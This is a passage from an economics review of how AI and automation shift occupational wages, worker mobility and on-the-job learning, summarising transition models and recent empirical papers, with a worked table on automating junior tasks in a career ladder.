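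Mobility gains offset about half of the wage loss in the transition model, compared with 20% for workers with large losses in the static model. Fan attributes the difference to the new abilities that workers draw each year in the transition model. A good machinist who would make a poor nurse this year can wait to switch until a year when nursing suits them, whereas in the static model their abilities never change.

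Fan points out that people are usually better than average at the job they already have, so they would lose more by moving if their abilities were permanent. The true gain for experienced workers is therefore probably well below half. The gains also come early in the model, because workers benefit from better prospects elsewhere as soon as they foresee them, while the wage losses build up over decades.

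### If AI spreads by 2030

In Fan's other simulation, AI shifts demand by 2030 as much as automation did over several decades, for the same exposure score. Employment absorbs less than a third of the shift at first, so pass-through starts above two-thirds. Employment absorbs roughly another third over the following decades. Relative pay in highly exposed occupations falls sharply until 2030 and then partly recovers. Workers offset about a third of the loss during the transition by changing occupation, compared with about half for automation.

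Fan chose the date and size of the shock for comparison, so the simulation isn't a forecast. It keeps his assumption that AI lowers demand in proportion to exposure. Workers in the model live forever, so nobody retires and no new generation enters. If young people respond strongly, the mix of occupations could change faster than it does in the simulation, although that wouldn't help established workers who can't move.

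Because workers adjust slowly, wage losses since 2022 are a poor guide to permanent losses unless one also knows how far workers have adjusted. Suppose AI caused the 4.9% relative fall in American pay that Azar and colleagues found by 2025, and pass-through so far has been 67%. The demand shock would then be about 7.3%. If demand fell no further and pass-through declined to 30%, the relative wage loss would shrink to about 2.2%.

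### Familiar skills and new generations

How long the adjustment takes depends partly on the skills that growing occupations require. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) compare the manufacturing innovations of the early 1900s with the spread of information and communications technology (ICT) from the 1980s. Workers adjusted faster to the manufacturing innovations because these required skills similar to those used in existing occupations. ICT required different skills, and older workers found it hard to move into the occupations that used it most, so the adjustment depended more on younger people.

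When the growing jobs require unfamiliar skills, few established workers can enter them, so the supply elasticity is low at first. Relative wages then change a lot, and the wage gap closes only as new generations train for the better-paid work. Since many of the jobs that gain in Fan's AI projections require skills that displaced analysts may lack, the transition could be slow even if AI itself is easy to use.

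American records fit the idea that adjustment happens more between generations than within a worker's career. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* follows more than 2.4 million workers from the 2000 census to 2020. Those whose initial occupation shrank by at least 25% earned about 5% less in total over the period, despite working slightly more quarters. Many changed occupation, but far from all did. Their children's later occupations were much less closely tied to the household head's occupation in 2000.

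Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, found that workers in declining occupations were 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. Nearly 70% moved sideways or down. Clustering would produce this pattern, but the ratio also depends on how many jobs each kind of occupation offers.

### First jobs that prepare people for later ones

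A first job also determines what a young worker learns. Fan's transition model leaves this out, since its workers draw new abilities each year regardless of what they did before. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, models this learning using a large set of résumés from LinkedIn profiles. In these résumés, young workers move quickly into better-paid and less routine occupations during their first ten years of work.

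An AI exposure score for someone's current occupation is a poor predictor of their future exposure. Financial analysts and programmers, for example, often become managers, who are less exposed to AI.

In Gaur's model, young people choose a first occupation partly for the skills it teaches, and firms decide what to automate. Gaur infers how much each occupation teaches from the occupations people later move to. If analysts often become managers, analysis probably teaches something that managers need. The inference is uncertain, because some people may become analysts because they already have an aptitude for management.

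Learning can reverse the sign of a cross-elasticity. In Fan's model, higher pay for analysts always reduces the number of managers. But if working as an analyst also teaches people to manage, higher pay for analysts can eventually increase the number of managers. Gaur calls such occupations complements in supply.

Through the same link, a shock to one occupation also affects occupations further up the career ladder. Suppose 60% of managers are former analysts, and automation reduces the number of people who start as analysts by 10%. After some years, there are about 6% fewer managers. If σ is 1.34 and demand for managers is unchanged, their relative pay rises by about 4.5%, which gives firms a reason to automate some of management too. In Gaur's calibrated model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the ladder.

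Despite this, changes in first-job choices lower pass-through in the long run. Young people avoid the automated occupation, so those who enter it are scarcer. Gaur finds that these choices also spread the gains from automation more evenly among workers with different skills. The benefit comes too late for mid-career workers, who chose their first job before the technology arrived.

Moves between occupations are only part of what makes a first job valuable. Siu, Foley and Cortes (2026), in *The Occupational Ladder*, found that moves into better-paying occupations add only modestly to average wage growth, mostly early in careers, according to EconoTimes' *NBER paper links widening career wage gaps to pay within occupations* (2026). Changes in people's pay relative to others in the same occupation do more to widen wage gaps over a career. Automation that changes what people learn within an occupation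 could therefore affect their pay even if they moved between occupations just as they do now.

### When automating junior work lowers output

In Gaur's model, young people's choices soften the effect of automation. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows how similar choices can make the whole economy poorer. Workers in its model live for two periods. They can join a sector with a career ladder, doing junior tasks first and senior tasks later, or take other work that requires no experience and pays the same at every age. Machines can do junior tasks at a fixed cost, but they can't do senior tasks.

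Once machines are cheaper than juniors, junior pay falls to the machine's cost. Senior pay rises because senior work is more valuable when junior work is cheap. The table applies the model's formula to a career that, before automation, pays $20 an hour in the first half and $40 in the second. The last column discounts second-half pay at an interest rate of 50% between the two halves, or about 2% a year over 20 years.

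| Machine's cost saving | Junior pay | Senior pay | Present value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | $40.00 | $46.67 |
| 10% | $18.00 | $42.16 | $46.11 |
| 40% | $12.00 | $51.64 | $46.43 |
| 60% | $8.00 | $63.25 | $50.16 |

With a 10% saving, total pay over the career rises from $60.00 to $60.16. But more of it comes later, so the career is worth less to someone starting out, and fewer people choose it. At this interest rate, the saving has to exceed about 42% before the career becomes more attractive than it was without machines.

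Output falls because the people who leave the ladder would have produced more by staying on it. Other work that pays $28 in each half of a career has the same present value as the original career, $46.67. A worker indifferent between the two will switch after a 10% cost saving, and their total pay falls from $60 to $56. Pay equals output in this model, so the economy loses $4. A tiny cost saving does not make up for such losses, but a large enough one raises the output of the people who remain on the ladder so much that total output rises.

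The result requires that junior and senior work complement each other, that experience raises pay, and that automation mainly replaces junior tasks. Automating senior tasks has the opposite effect, because it raises junior pay and attracts people to the career. Asriyan and colleagues show that the result still holds when working lives are longer and borrowing is limited. It doesn't depend on a market failure. People who are already senior gain from the higher pay without having earned the lower junior pay, so any policy that prevents the fall in output would hurt someone.

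The damage is also slow to appear. Output rises at first, because the economy still has its old supply of experienced workers and can now do junior work more cheaply. Output falls below its original level only when the smaller group of juniors reaches senior jobs.

The conclusion about pass-through differs from Gaur's mainly because machines in this model can replace any number of juniors at the same cost. Junior pay therefore doesn't recover, however few young people enter the occupation. In the terms used earlier, σ is infinite and pass-through is complete. Fewer entrants can raise pay in an occupation only if machines can't do all the work the missing entrants would have done.

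Asriyan and colleagues also apply the model to the use of robots in the United States, where robots replaced junior tasks more than senior ones. With realistic cost savings, total output rose when measured to include the value of time outside the labor force, but so many people left the labor force that the growth in GDP almost disappeared. In industry data, automation concentrated in junior tasks was associated with larger employment losses, an older workforce and pay that rose more steeply with age. Those patterns fit the theory, but a hiring freeze alone would also make the workforce older, so they don't show that later generations lacked experience.

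### When firms ignore what workers learn

*Immiserizing Automation* assumes that juniors who get jobs learn as much as before. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people learn faster when workers do more of the tasks, and they become managers once they have learned enough. Managers use the technology that automates tasks to create and maintain new ones. Cheaper AI can therefore take away tasks that people learn from, or help managers create more of them.

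Which effect is stronger depends first on the economy's capacity for learning. That capacity is high when people learn quickly from each task, there is room for many new tasks, and returns to scale in each task are high. When it is low, the model has a single outcome for each price of the technology, as in the standard task model, but when it is high, the same technology can lead to two different outcomes.

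Afrouzi and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the first, wages are low, firms automate little, and people learn quickly. Cheaper technology helps managers create more tasks, which speeds up learning and produces more skilled managers. In the second, which they call a human-capital trap, wages are higher, so firms automate more and people learn slowly. Cheaper technology here pushes learning further toward zero. Output and the lifetime welfare of new workers are higher in the first outcome, but profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to prefer the first.

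Firms ignore the effect on learning because the skills are useful throughout the industry, and a junior may take them to a competitor. One worker can't solve the problem by accepting lower pay, since the firm's decision to automate depends on the cost of many workers. The market outcome is therefore inefficient, unlike in *Immiserizing Automation*. A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from creating tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automation and subsidizing spending on new tasks at the same rate.

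Two related models focus on the bargain between one novice and one expert. In Garicano and Rayo's model, training continues despite AI if it is still worth enough to the pair. In Ide's model, novices can't borrow and their pay can't fall below a floor, so they can't pay for enough training and firms automate too much. In models like these, low starting pay can be a good sign, because it may be how young people pay to learn.

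### Evidence that would separate the models

Junior pay alone can't settle which model is right, but the timing of pay changes is more informative. If Gaur is right, relative pay in automated entry jobs should partly recover as fewer young people choose them, but it shouldn't recover if machines set the price of junior work. *Immiserizing Automation* also predicts that senior pay rises as soon as firms automate, whereas a shortage of managers caused by fewer entrants would take years to develop. Azar and colleagues' mostly estimated figures show no clear change in senior starting pay, which is only weak evidence against an immediate rise.

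Data on where young people go instead would also help. The 19% gap in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found does less harm if those who missed out found other jobs that teach similar skills. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Following them for ten years would show whether they still reach senior jobs by another route, as Gaur's model allows.

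The problem may be confined to particular fields. Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* that recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly in summer 2026 relative to earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Unemployment figures also don't count graduates who settle for jobs that teach them less.

Learning is the hardest part to observe. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which people randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer skills. This supports the first half of their mechanism, that people learn more slowly when they do less of the work themselves, but it doesn't test the second half, that AI helps managers create new work to learn from. The Danish chatbot users who now check AI output have new tasks, but nobody yet knows whether such tasks train future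 managers as well as the old ones did.

*Path Dependence in the Labor Market* (Bruhn, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a first occupation affects later earnings, using 35 test-score cutoffs that determine which US Army occupations recruits can enter. Recruits just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical, so later differences between them reflect their first occupation. Differences in pay between occupations explained over 60% of the variation in long-run effects, and a better-paid first occupation seemed to raise later earnings about one for one.

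Bruhn and colleagues cite research showing that over 66% of lifetime wage growth occurs in the first ten years of a career, which is why first jobs matter so much. Their own results don't separate what people learn from the advantage of entering a well-paid occupation. Repeating the comparison before and after AI takes over an occupation's junior tasks would come closer to separating the two. If later recruits gained less from the same first job at the same starting pay, the job had probably become worse training.
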